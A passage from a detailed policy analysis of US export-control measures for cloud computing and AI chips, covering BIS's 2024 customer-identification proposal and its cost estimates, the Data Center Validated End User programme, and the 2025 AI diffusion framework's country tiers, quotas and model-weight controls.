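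The first half of that answer is correct for much of what a report would contain. The GDPR protects information about living people, so it mostly does not cover a company's name or the number of chips it rents. It does cover the names of beneficial owners and, in many cases, email and IP addresses.

The second half is more doubtful, because under the GDPR a legal duty justifies processing personal data only if EU or member state law imposes it. A German reseller therefore could not rely on an American regulation as its legal duty. It would need another ground, probably its legitimate interest in keeping its supplier, and would have to weigh that interest against its customers' rights. It would also need a lawful way to send customers' details to the United States. BIS did not say which exemption it meant. These problems do not rule out tenancy notification, but they favour reports about companies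 over reports about people.

### What BIS expected the rule to cost

BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. For the low figure, it counted a core group of IaaS providers operating in the United States and assumed that none sold through domestic resellers. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 US firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020. BIS conceded that the rule would probably not cover most of these resellers because they do not resell cloud capacity, and that it had no data on how many do.

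The tables in the Federal Register (2024) put the yearly cost to US firms at between $276,633 and about $171.7 million, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a discount rate of 7 percent. At 3 percent the range is almost the same, $270,672 to $170.9 million, because most of the costs recur every year.

| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
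| Writing an identification programme | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Running it | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating it | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports from resellers and on foreign customers, including training runs | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

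The high total is about 620 times the low one, largely because BIS did not know how many firms the rule would cover. The row that includes training reports makes up about 9 percent of the total at either end, or between $4,084 and $11,000 a year per firm. Identity checks on ordinary customers made up nearly all the expected cost, so on these figures a rule limited to very large customers would have been cheap.

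Some of BIS's cost assumptions look too low. Its estimate for running a programme works out at 33 to 330 hours of a manager's time per firm per year. BIS allowed 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and record the result, so those hours would cover about 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. The biggest cloud companies must open far more than that. The estimate also leaves out existing customers, whom the rule would have covered.

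BIS estimated that reporting a training run would take another 20 minutes on average. That may be enough time to copy a customer's details from a file, but it is hardly enough to ask a tenant how it will protect its model weights and then certify the answer. BIS also appears to have miscalculated its own costs. It gives $409,200 for two officials each spending ten hours per notification on 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, but the total would be just over $1 million.

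BIS left foreign resellers' own compliance costs out of the totals because they would fall on foreign companies. It also said it was "unable to estimate" how many foreign resellers there were, since US providers treat that information as proprietary. The US government knew even less about who was renting from those resellers. For its calculations, BIS assumed that roughly half of US providers had at least one foreign reseller, and asked the public whether that was right. It expected to make better estimates once providers had begun to file.

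### Would the subsidiary exclusion have emptied the rule abroad?

The exclusion fits the wording of the 2021 order, which defines a US IaaS product as one that a US person owns or that someone operates on US territory. A subsidiary in Ireland is not a US person. If it rents out servers it owns in Frankfurt, the service meets neither condition.

The result depends on who signs the contract with the tenant and who owns the machines:

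| Who signs with the foreign tenant | Machines | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| US parent company, or its foreign branch | The parent's, in Virginia or Frankfurt | Yes |
| Foreign subsidiary with a reseller account at the parent | The parent's, in Virginia or Frankfurt | Probably, with the subsidiary as a foreign reseller |
| Foreign subsidiary with an internal agreement and no account | The parent's, in Virginia or Frankfurt | Unclear |
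| Foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary's own, in Frankfurt | No |

The third row is uncertain because of the definition of a foreign reseller, a foreign person who has opened an IaaS account in order to resell the service. Companies in the same group may share capacity without opening accounts with each other, under an agreement very different from a customer's, and BIS did not explain whether such an agreement counted as an account.

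Even with the exclusion, the rule would still have covered foreigners who rented directly from an American company and, through the reseller provisions, those who rented from an independent foreign reseller. But large US cloud companies commonly sign up foreign customers through local subsidiaries, so the rule's reach abroad would often have depended on contracts that the providers drafted. To avoid reporting, a provider could have moved its foreign servers and customers into a subsidiary, although tax and existing contracts would have made this slow.

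The 2024 proposal excluded foreign subsidiaries of US cloud providers. If a Shanghai company had rented 100,000 H100s for a training run from a US provider's Malaysian subsidiary, and the subsidiary owned the servers, nobody would have had to report the run, and the US government would not have learned about the customer. But the exclusion would also have spared the subsidiary a conflict with local data-protection law and let it compete with local providers on equal terms.

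### After the comments closed

BIS had expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule. It had not published one by 20 January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Order 14110. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs but did not cancel the proposal, which had never been binding.

The identity checks were older and rested on a separate order, Order 13984, which Trump himself had signed in his first term. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on security regulation, reports in *OMB Approves BIS Cyber-Enabled Activities NPRM* (2024) that Commerce sent the proposal to the White House budget office on 16 August. The blog gives the year as 2024, but it must have been 2023, since the office cleared the text in January 2024. Commerce had therefore submitted a draft more than two months before President Biden signed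 the AI order, and the parts on AI were presumably added during the review.

Order 13984 still appears to be in force. *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021) explains that it rests on the national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in Order 13694 in April 2015. Trump issued an order narrowing federal cybersecurity policy on 6 June 2025, but its title does not mention Order 13984, and Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* describes an amendment to Order 13694.

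That leaves the parts of the proposal on different footings:

- Identity checks by US providers and the special measures against hackers still have Order 13984 behind them.
- Identity checks by foreign resellers lost their explicit mandate. Commerce could still argue for them, because Order 13984 also covers any foreigner who is a "sub-lessee" of a US product.
- Training reports lost theirs too, and Order 13984 does not mention AI. Commerce would probably have to rely on the 2019 order on communications technology or ask for a new one.

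The proposal's formal statement of legal authority cited the 2019 and 2021 orders but not Order 14110. A government lawyer might try to use that omission to defend the training reports, but the explanatory text traces them to Order 14110 throughout.

Order 13984 also puts little pressure on Commerce to finish the rule. It says the Secretary "shall propose" regulations for public comment, which Commerce did in January 2024, and an agency can leave a proposal pending for years. To revive this one, Commerce would probably seek comments again, because the market has changed a lot since 2024 and half of the text rests on a revoked order.

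Twice a year the government publishes an agenda of the regulations that agencies are working on, and the autumn 2023 agenda included the identity rule. The rule is missing from two later summaries of Commerce entries that affect international trade, both published by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* covers an agenda with target dates from July 2025. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, from 2026, sorts rules into short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn, and doesn't list the proposal in any category.

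The firm chooses which entries to include, so the omission does not prove that Commerce has dropped the rule, but it does suggest that nobody there is actively working on it. As of early October 2026, the proposal seems dormant, with no final rule and no sign of a formal withdrawal.

Commerce's 2025 list of planned rules also includes a proposed rule on cloud and data-centre products from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. Because it concerns suppliers, such as a Chinese cloud company selling to Americans, it would not identify Chinese customers of American cloud companies. The 2026 list has a long-term project on "certain transactions involving data centers", which may be the same work under another name.

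## Data Center Validated End User status: customer information in exchange for chips

While the 2024 proposal was waiting at the Commerce Department, BIS began asking for cloud customers' names another way, by opening its Validated End User (VEU) programme to data centres on 2 October 2024. Once BIS had approved an operator, suppliers could ship it AI chips without applying for a licence each time. In exchange, the operator had to tell BIS who its customers were and let US officials visit.

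BIS had run the Validated End User (VEU) programme since 2007, but only for companies in China and India. The Federal Register (2024) printed the new rule with a list of the eleven approved users, most of them chip companies such as Samsung and Applied Materials. BIS renamed their status "General" VEU and called the new one "Data Center" VEU. It issued the rule as final without asking for comments, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from that step, so nobody could file objections like those the cloud proposal had drawn. BIS expected about ten applications.

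### Which data centres qualified

A data centre qualified if it was in a country for which BIS required a licence to ship advanced AI chips, unless that country was in Group D:5, the arms embargo list. At the time, the licence requirement covered mainly Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missiles) and D:5. That left countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as the likely candidates. The October provision on eligible destinations did not exclude Macau, which the chip rules usually treat like a D:5 country, but BIS excluded it by name three months later.

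Malaysia was outside the scheme because suppliers could ship chips there without a licence. A Singaporean firm with a data centre in Malaysia and a tenant in Shanghai would have had no reason to apply for the status. The United States could use the scheme to collect tenants' names only where it already required a licence to ship chips.

Either the operator or an exporter acting on its behalf could apply. The approval covered everything on the US control list that a data centre needed and that required a licence for that country, except military items and items controlled for missile technology or crime control. The operator could move the chips within the country only to another of its approved sites and could use them only at its "own facility", a phrase that leaves it unclear whether a firm that keeps its servers in a rented hall could have qualified. Holders of General status could also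 use a facility over which they had effective control.

### What the application asked

Every applicant had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with governments or militaries. It had to list the items it wanted and the addresses where it would use them, and a person with authority to bind the company had to sign a promise to follow the rules. Data-centre applicants also had to supply:

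- an explanation of why the data centre needed the controlled items;
- any business with organisations on the Entity List (foreign parties that BIS has singled out for tighter controls) or BIS's list of military end users;
- the physical and network security at each site, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to its systems;
- a security plan, including how the operator would log activity, investigate incidents and manage tenants' identities and access;
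- the computing power required for each kind of use;
- a plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the supply chain;
- training and procedures for complying with US export controls.

Finally, the applicant had to provide "a list of current and potential customers of the data center", unless a law forbade it or there were similarly exceptional circumstances.

The list covered many more customers than the training reports in the 2024 proposal. It had no size threshold and no exception for local companies, so an operator in Riyadh would have had to name any Saudi hospital or ministry that rented a few servers.

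The list was also less detailed, since BIS did not ask for the customers' beneficial owners, payment details or IP addresses. An operator that sold capacity to a reseller could comply by naming the reseller as its customer, without knowing who rented from the reseller. BIS could ask for additional information while it evaluated an application, so an official who noticed a reseller on the list could have asked who its customers were.

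BIS did not define "potential" customers either. The word might mean companies that have signed for future capacity, companies in negotiations, or every company the operator hopes to sell to. Many customers would object to an operator disclosing their talks to a foreign government, and the exception for legal prohibitions would not clearly have helped, since a confidentiality clause in a draft contract is a private promise rather than a law. But a new data centre has few current customers, so without information on potential ones the committee would have learned almost nothing about who was going to use the chips.

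BIS acknowledged that data centres faced more barriers to entry than applicants for General status, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

### How the committee decides

The End-User Review Committee, chaired by the Department of Commerce, decides on applications. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies as appropriate. *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out its procedures, which date from 2007. Approval requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it, while removal requires only a majority, or three of the four departments. A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to a more senior interagency committee.

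The committee has 30 days to decide once all its members have the complete application. Time spent waiting for more information does not count, so a single question about a tenant could extend the review by weeks. The US government can also nominate a data centre, but the operator may decline.

An approved operator would receive a letter listing the items it could import and the conditions it had to meet. BIS's examples of conditions in the rule included keeping out people working for companies or countries of concern, accepting inspections, and promising to "not provide computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern". BIS gave no figure for the thresholds and would adapt the conditions to each case in the letters.

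The condition on computing power would have let BIS work around its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. An operator in Abu Dhabi that accepted the condition could not have rented a large cluster to the Shanghai company, even though no export rule applied to the rental itself. The obligation would have attached to the chips and their owner, so it would have covered foreign operators as well as American ones, an advantage over the 2024 proposal.

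BIS publishes the name and location of each approved user and the items it may receive. The list has no column for conditions, so outsiders would not have learned from it which tenants an operator had agreed to turn away.

### What the host government had to promise

According to the rule's preamble, an operator's national government "will need to engage the Commerce and State Departments" to give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. The committee would also consider how good the country's export controls were and whether its government supported the international export-control arrangements, and the assurances could cover these subjects too.

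It is less certain how firm the requirement for host government assurances was. Under the regulation, the committee had to consider the country's export controls, but the text did not mention assurances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), was ambiguous. The bureau wrote that certain assurances had to be in place before any approval, but also that the programme "may include" assurances by the host government. Since every department had a veto, the State Department could probably have insisted on them anyway.

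BIS did not publish a model text. A host government could have promised to stop chips from leaving the country and to admit US inspectors without promising anything about tenants. It could also have limited what operators disclosed, because a local law against revealing customers' names would have counted as a legal prohibition. An operator could then have omitted its customer list and remained eligible, though a committee that must agree unanimously might have refused to approve an applicant whose customers it could not see.

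### Hearing about tenants after approval

When an operator applies, it lists its current and prospective customers. Customers who come later matter just as much for notification, and the October 2024 rule provided two ways to learn about them.

| | Customer list in the application | Half-yearly report | Report of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Current and potential | Current | Any whose arrival is a "material or substantive" change |
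| Content | A list | A list, with a description of each customer's use | Not specified |
| Timing | Before approval | 15 July and 15 January | Promptly |
| Recipient | BIS, for the review committee | BIS | BIS |

Every six months, operators had to send BIS a report with an inventory of the chips, their arrival dates, a description of how the operator was using its computing power and "a list of current customers with a description of their utilization". This came close to a tenancy notification. It went further than the 2024 proposal in one respect, since the proposal did not require operators to report the purpose of the work.

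However, the reports would have come late, since the January report covered the second half of the previous year. If the Shanghai company had started training on 100,000 H100s on 1 July and finished 29 days later, the operator would not have had to report its name until 15 January, more than five months after the run ended. Under the 2024 proposal, the report would have arrived by day 30 at the latest. The operator might also have left the company out, since a tenant that departed in July was no longer a "current" customer in January. BIS presumably wanted operators to list everyone who had rented during the period, but the text did not make that clear.

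The operator had to report some changes without waiting for the next half-yearly customer list. Everything in an application counted as a continuing statement of fact, and the operator had to report "any material or substantive change relating to the authorization" promptly. BIS did not set a threshold, so the operator would have had to judge which new customers counted. A new tenant renting half the data centre, or one with a parent company in a D:5 country, was more likely to count than a small account. Because the application contained a customer list, one could argue that every new customer was a change to it, but that reading would make the half-yearly list largely redundant, and BIS probably did not want a letter about each small account.

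BIS could check reports about chips better than reports about customers. Foreign firms that shipped chips on to a data centre from a third country also had to file half-yearly reports, with quantities and values, which BIS could compare with the operator's inventory. Only the operator reported on its customers. To check the customer list, BIS said it would periodically review the operator's records and could do so on site. An official there could have compared the list with invoices and access logs, which would probably have revealed a missing tenant, or at least a missing reseller.

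### Why an operator might agree

Cloud companies had good reason to resist the 2024 proposal. Complying would have added paperwork and annoyed some customers, and the proposal offered providers little in return.

In its press release, BIS described VEU status as facilitated access to "predictable exports and reexports" in return for a commitment to meet US national security requirements. *Validated End-User Program*, an archived web page about the original scheme, explained that any exporter could ship an approved item as soon as it received an order, with "no uncertainty about whether a license application will be approved". This certainty may be worth more to an operator building a data centre in stages than the time saved on forms, because the operator has to commit to land, power and customers long before the last servers arrive.

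The scheme was also voluntary. A refusal created no new licence requirement, and an unsuccessful applicant could still receive chips if its suppliers obtained ordinary licences, though officials could ask about tenants then too. For an operator in a country where chips needed a licence, VEU status meant answering the questions thoroughly once and then again twice a year. By contrast, US cloud providers facing the 2024 proposal had been free to sell without answering such questions.

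This kind of bargain tends to attract the operators with the least to hide. A data centre whose main customers were Chinese would have lost business by applying, and its customer list would have given the committee reasons to refuse. A company that rented mostly to local banks could have provided its list easily. If applications had come mainly from operators of the second kind, Washington would have learned mostly about tenants that were of little concern to it. This effect would have been weaker wherever BIS asked all licence applicants the same questions.

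### Did any data centre get the status?

BIS appears never to have publicly granted Data Center Validated End User status. All eleven entries on the October 2024 list had General status, but the new programme had opened only that day. When BIS amended the list in September 2025, it only removed names. An unannounced approval would have been of little use, because an operator could receive chips only after BIS had named it and its locations in the regulations. BIS has not said how many operators applied or what happened to their applications. For the largest projects in the Gulf, the US government negotiated individual licences instead.

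The programme had little time to work in its original form. In January 2025, BIS split the status into a universal version for companies building in many countries and a national version for those building in one, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters. The split was part of a framework that BIS dropped within months. An operator that had begun to prepare an application in October would have had to start again under different conditions.

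The authorization was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in the summer of 2026. On 17 July, the government's online edition, the eCFR, listed section 748.15 and its supplements under *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, and a 26 August copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still contained the guidelines for data centres. The rules therefore still allowed operators to apply, but the text does not show whether the committee was handling applications.

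By June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* had narrowed the customer-list requirement to applicants for national status. A company seeking universal status must still describe how it manages tenants' access but does not have to name the tenants. The guidelines also require a report every six months on the quantities, types and locations of chips at each facility, but the report does not have to cover tenants.

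### The factories that lost their status

The history of General status gives some idea of how much a data centre could rely on an approval. Samsung's chip factory in Xi'an and SK hynix's in Wuxi had been on the list since 2013, and in October 2023 BIS widened their approvals to cover almost everything under US export jurisdiction except the most advanced lithography equipment.

Less than two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on 2 September, removed both factories and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) from the list with effect from 31 December 2025, giving them 120 days' notice. BIS took no public comments beforehand and gave no reason in the rule beyond stating that the committee had decided.

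BIS expected the removals to add 1,000 licence applications a year, or more than 300 for each company, which is the best available measure of what VEU status saves. A data centre would save less, because it buys a few kinds of equipment in bulk, while a chip factory constantly needs parts, chemicals and tools. BIS estimated that the extra paperwork would take 495 hours in total, about half an hour per application. The bigger loss for the companies was the certainty described on the archived page, because officials could now refuse any of those applications.

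The three factories were in China, a D:5 country toward which US policy had been tightening since 2022. Data centres in D:5 countries could not get the new status. An operator in Abu Dhabi could reasonably expect better treatment, but it would have had no stronger legal protection. The same committee could remove a data centre by the same majority vote, and the October 2024 rule let BIS revise, suspend or revoke either kind of status entirely or in part. The committee's procedures do not call for consulting the host government before a removal.

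This makes the bargain less attractive to operators. An operator hands over its customer list at the start and cannot take it back, while the chips arrive over several years and can stop at 120 days' notice or less. If an operator doubts that the approval will last, it will give up less to get it. It may also lose customers who value privacy in exchange for a benefit that turns out to be temporary. However, the factories stayed on the list for more than a decade before BIS removed them, which is longer than the useful life of most AI chips.

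### Could a treaty use the same design?

A treaty on cloud tenants would need host states to cooperate, and the VEU scheme provided for this better than the 2024 proposal did. The proposal gave the governments of foreign resellers no say, whereas under the VEU rule the host government was supposed to talk to Washington before any approval. The operator also agreed to inspections in advance, with its government's knowledge, which avoids the usual problem of one state's officials inspecting a company in another without prior agreement.

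The national status introduced in 2025 made the host government's consent an explicit condition, because it requires an arrangement between the two governments. If either side ends the arrangement, the operator may lose its status. As with a treaty from which either party can withdraw, this gives the host government some leverage. Customer information could also stop flowing just when relations between the two governments are at their worst.

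Operators had to send their reports to BIS's Office of Exporter Services, but the rule did not require them to send copies to the host government or the tenant's home state. If a Kenyan bank had rented capacity in Abu Dhabi, the US government would have received the bank's name and a description of its work, but the Kenyan government would not have. The Emirati government could have asked for the same list, perhaps as a condition of its assurances, but it would have had to arrange that itself.

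The United States offered no similar information in return. No report to Abu Dhabi would have listed an Emirati company that rented chips in Virginia. Washington would have had little to send, because BIS never finished the 2024 proposal, which left the United States without a rule for learning about such tenants. A government that asks its partners for tenant lists will probably have to produce some of its own.

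The scheme also depended on US control over the chips, because operators would name their customers to get hardware that required US permission. Most states have nothing comparable to offer, so a treaty among them would need another incentive, such as mutual access to information or a shared rule that operators could not escape by moving. Under the October 2024 rule, if BIS stopped requiring a licence for a chip, the conditions attached to that chip also ended. BIS could still review the records of earlier shipments, but any limit on renting those chips to certain tenants would have lapsed, even if the tenants were still there.

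## The 2025 diffusion framework: country tiers and conditions on cloud operators

Under the 2024 Validated End User scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could ask for customer lists only in countries where AI chips already needed a licence. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country. The rule also created an export control on the trained weights of the most powerful AI models. Together, the two controls let BIS set conditions on who could rent chips and what they could train on them.

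BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. They never had to, because BIS announced before that deadline that it would withdraw the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.

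### Three groups of countries

The licence requirement applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and to some slower chips with high performance for their size. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS treated destinations differently depending on how much it trusted them. Lawyers called the groups tiers, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists their members.

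| Tier | Destinations | What a buyer there could expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Usually no licence, if the buyer signed a certificate |
| 2 | Every other country outside Tier 3 | A licence, up to a national quota |
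| 3 | Macau and the 22 countries in Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost certain refusal |

BIS said it chose allies whose governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners. It did not explain how it had judged individual countries against these criteria. It placed India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the middle tier.

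Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts about 120 countries under quotas. That looks low, since subtracting the named countries from the 193 UN members leaves about 150.

Under the new rule, the operator of the Malaysian data centre in the earlier example would also have needed a licence, an exception or an approved status, and BIS could have attached conditions to any of these.

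### How headquarters counted

A company's tier depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it was located. The exception for allies covered a buyer in an allied country only if the buyer and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in one. A Singaporean company could not use it to equip a data centre in Frankfurt. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo faced the same presumption of denial as its parent in Shanghai, so officials would refuse a licence unless they found a strong reason to grant it.

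This test was simpler than the 2024 cloud proposal's search for beneficial owners. A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese corporation would have counted as Chinese wherever its manager lived. The test's weakness was that a start-up with Chinese founders and investors but a London head office would have counted as British. BIS added no definition of a headquarters to help exporters judge whether the London office was genuine.

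The regulation also left some cases unsettled. If the Singaporean company applied for an ordinary licence for Frankfurt, one paragraph set a presumption of approval because Germany was an ally. Another paragraph allowed approval only up to a quota because the company came from a middle-tier country, but Germany had no quota.

### Quotas for the middle tier

Small purchases did not need a licence. Under a low-volume exception, any buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Tier 3. The exporter had to ship without a distributor and send BIS the buyer's signed statement within 30 days. It also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, a cluster of 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, the size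 of training run that concerned BIS.

Larger purchases counted against a national quota. Each middle-tier country could receive licences for a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s. Officials would presume in favour of approval until the country reached that total and refuse applications afterwards. Washington could raise the quota to up to double, about 100,000 H100s, for a government that gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

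BIS required a purchase order with every application and generally limited licences to one year, which made it harder for companies to reserve quota they did not intend to use. BIS also planned to publish each country's running total on its website, where other governments could have read it. The total would have shown how much computing power BIS had licensed to a country, but not which companies owned or rented it.

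The quota was too large to prevent a country from training a powerful model. If all 50,000 H100s were in one data centre, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. BIS expected the leading AI companies to move well beyond that size by 2027, and said it aimed to let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier.

### Universal and national status

Companies that wanted more chips could apply for one of two new forms of Data Center Validated End User status, universal or national. Chips obtained under either status did not count against the host country's quota. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the owner of the chips had to apply, and had to name the other companies involved if it could not vouch for everything itself. If a different company operated the machines, that company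 needed its own status.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, within three limits:

- no more than 25 percent of the company's total AI computing power could be outside the United States and the allied countries;
- no more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group;
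- an American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

A French company with universal status that owns 100,000 identical chips must keep at least 75,000 of them in the United States and the allied countries. It may put at most 7,000 in any one middle-tier country, so it needs data centres in at least four of those countries to place the other 25,000 there. An American company of the same size faces the same limits and must also keep at least 50,000 chips in the United States. The totals include chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries, so a company could not avoid the limits by splitting itself up.

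The 7 percent limit kept clusters in the middle tier small. If the French company's chips are H100s, the 7,000 in one country would need nearly 14 months to perform 10^26 operations. The company would have to own more than 1.4 million chips to place 100,000 in a single middle-tier country.

National status worked the other way round. Companies from any country outside Tier 3 could apply, but they needed a separate approval for each country in which they wanted to build. There was no percentage limit. Each approved company instead had its own ceiling in each country, which rose over time:

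| Period | Ceiling per company in each country (TPP) | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS set these ceilings to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. By 2027, one approved company could have owned more than six times as many chips in a country as all unapproved companies there combined could buy under the ordinary quota. BIS wanted a wide gap because it hoped the quotas would push operators to accept the conditions of approval.

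### What approved operators had to do

Both kinds of holder had to meet the security standards of FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline the US government uses for commercial cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. The guidelines also required windowless server rooms and, at each site, either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country. They had until January 2026 to meet the main computer and personnel security rules.

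An operator had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in Tier 3 countries. It also had to report Tier 3 shareholders and lenders, except for investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower.

Operators had to report twice a year how many chips of each type they had installed at each site, and account for any they had lost, scrapped or sold. A company with universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data centre and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could prove that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

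Only operators with national status had to include their customers in these reports. BIS still required them to list their customers, as under the 2024 scheme, but no longer asked how each customer used the computing power.

### The control on model weights

The new export control applied to the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them. BIS illustrated how to count operations with a simple network that uses every weight on every piece of training data. For each piece, the forward pass, which produces an output, takes two operations per weight, and the backward pass, which corrects the weights, takes four. A network with N weights and D pieces of training data therefore needs 6 × N × D operations. By this formula, a language model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or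 word fragments).

A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and by default officials would deny one for a company based outside the allied group. But companies based in the United States or an allied country could store their weights anywhere outside Tier 3 without a licence, if the facility met the main security rules for approved data centres.

BIS extended the control to models trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. If the Shanghai company had trained a large enough model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips, the weights would have been subject to US export law, even if no American company took part and no data passed through the United States.

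The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. Any condition on tenants that referred to controlled models would have covered fewer and fewer training runs unless closed models grew at the same pace.

### From weights to tenants

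The 2025 rule did not change BIS's 2009 opinion that renting out computing capacity is not an export. But customers can download the models they train on rented capacity, and once exporting a model's weights required a licence, a download without one could be an illegal export.

BIS dealt with this by adding a "red flag" to the warning signs it publishes to help companies recognise suspicious transactions. It applied when a company provided infrastructure as a service, or other computing services, to help train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the allied group. BIS said the provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. It warned that if the weights were exported without a licence, the provider would have aided and abetted the violation.

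This fits the 2009 reasoning, because a provider can help someone break export law without being the exporter. A provider that noticed the warning sign and chose not to ask would also have found it hard to claim ignorance.

BIS's explanation was narrower than the text it adopted. The preamble describes a US provider, located in the United States, that rents to the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The parties hand over the weights inside the country, and the danger is that the subsidiary will pass them to its parent. The text of the warning has no such limits and would also have covered a Brazilian laboratory renting directly in Virginia or a French provider renting to an Indian company in Paris.

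Two other provisions restricted tenants more firmly. Before receiving chips under the exception for allies, a buyer had to sign a certificate that it would not rent them out to train controlled models for companies outside the allied group without permission from BIS. Holders of universal or national status had to accept a similar condition.

| | Applied to | Customers it covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
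| Ally's certificate | Owners of chips bought under the exception for allies | Companies with a location, headquarters or ultimate parent outside the allied group | No renting to train a controlled model without permission |
| Condition of universal or national status | The approved company, its parents and subsidiaries | Companies with headquarters outside the allied group | No renting to train a controlled model without permission |
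| Warning sign | Any company providing the computing | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the allied group | Ask about export, and apply for a licence or tell the customer to |

Because the status condition covered the whole corporate group, it could have applied to data centres in the United States. An American cloud company that obtained universal status to build in Brazil would have had to refuse a Shanghai company that wanted to train a controlled model in Virginia. An American competitor without the status would only have had to heed the warning sign.

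All three provisions did not cover smaller training runs or the use of finished models. A Shanghai company could have rented 20,000 H100s in Frankfurt for two months and performed about 4 × 10^25 operations without triggering any of them. The quotas did not limit rentals either, because they depended on where the chips were. If Poland had used up its quota of 50,000 H100s, a Polish company could still have rented thousands more in Germany.

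The provisions also depended on facts that a provider might not have. To tell whether a tenant's model was controlled, the provider would have needed to know how many operations the tenant planned to use and, if another closed model had generated more than 10 percent of the training data, how many operations had gone into that model as well. In the preamble, BIS described the ally's certificate as a promise not to provide access "sufficient to train" a controlled model, which a provider could judge from the size of the rental. But the certificate itself referred only to access "for training" such a model, so the provider would have needed to know the customer's purpose.

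### What BIS would have learned about tenants

How much BIS learned would have depended on how the chips reached the data centre.

| How the operator got its chips | What BIS would have received about tenants |
|---|---|
| Exception for allies | No names. For owners receiving 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s), a copy of the certificate |
| Low-volume exception | Nothing |
| Ordinary licence | Nothing automatically, though BIS could have asked or added a condition |
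| Universal status | No names, but chip numbers for each site |
| National status | Current and potential customers on application, then current customers every six months |
| Purchase and use inside the United States | Nothing, unless somebody applied for a licence to export a model |

The warning sign would not have filled these gaps. A provider could have accepted a tenant's credible statement that it had no plans to export its model, and filed nothing. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required a report on a foreign customer's large training run whether or not the model was to be exported. The diffusion rule set the threshold that the proposal lacked, 10^26 operations, with no minimum cluster size, so it would have covered the long runs on smaller clusters that the interim test in President Biden's AI order missed.

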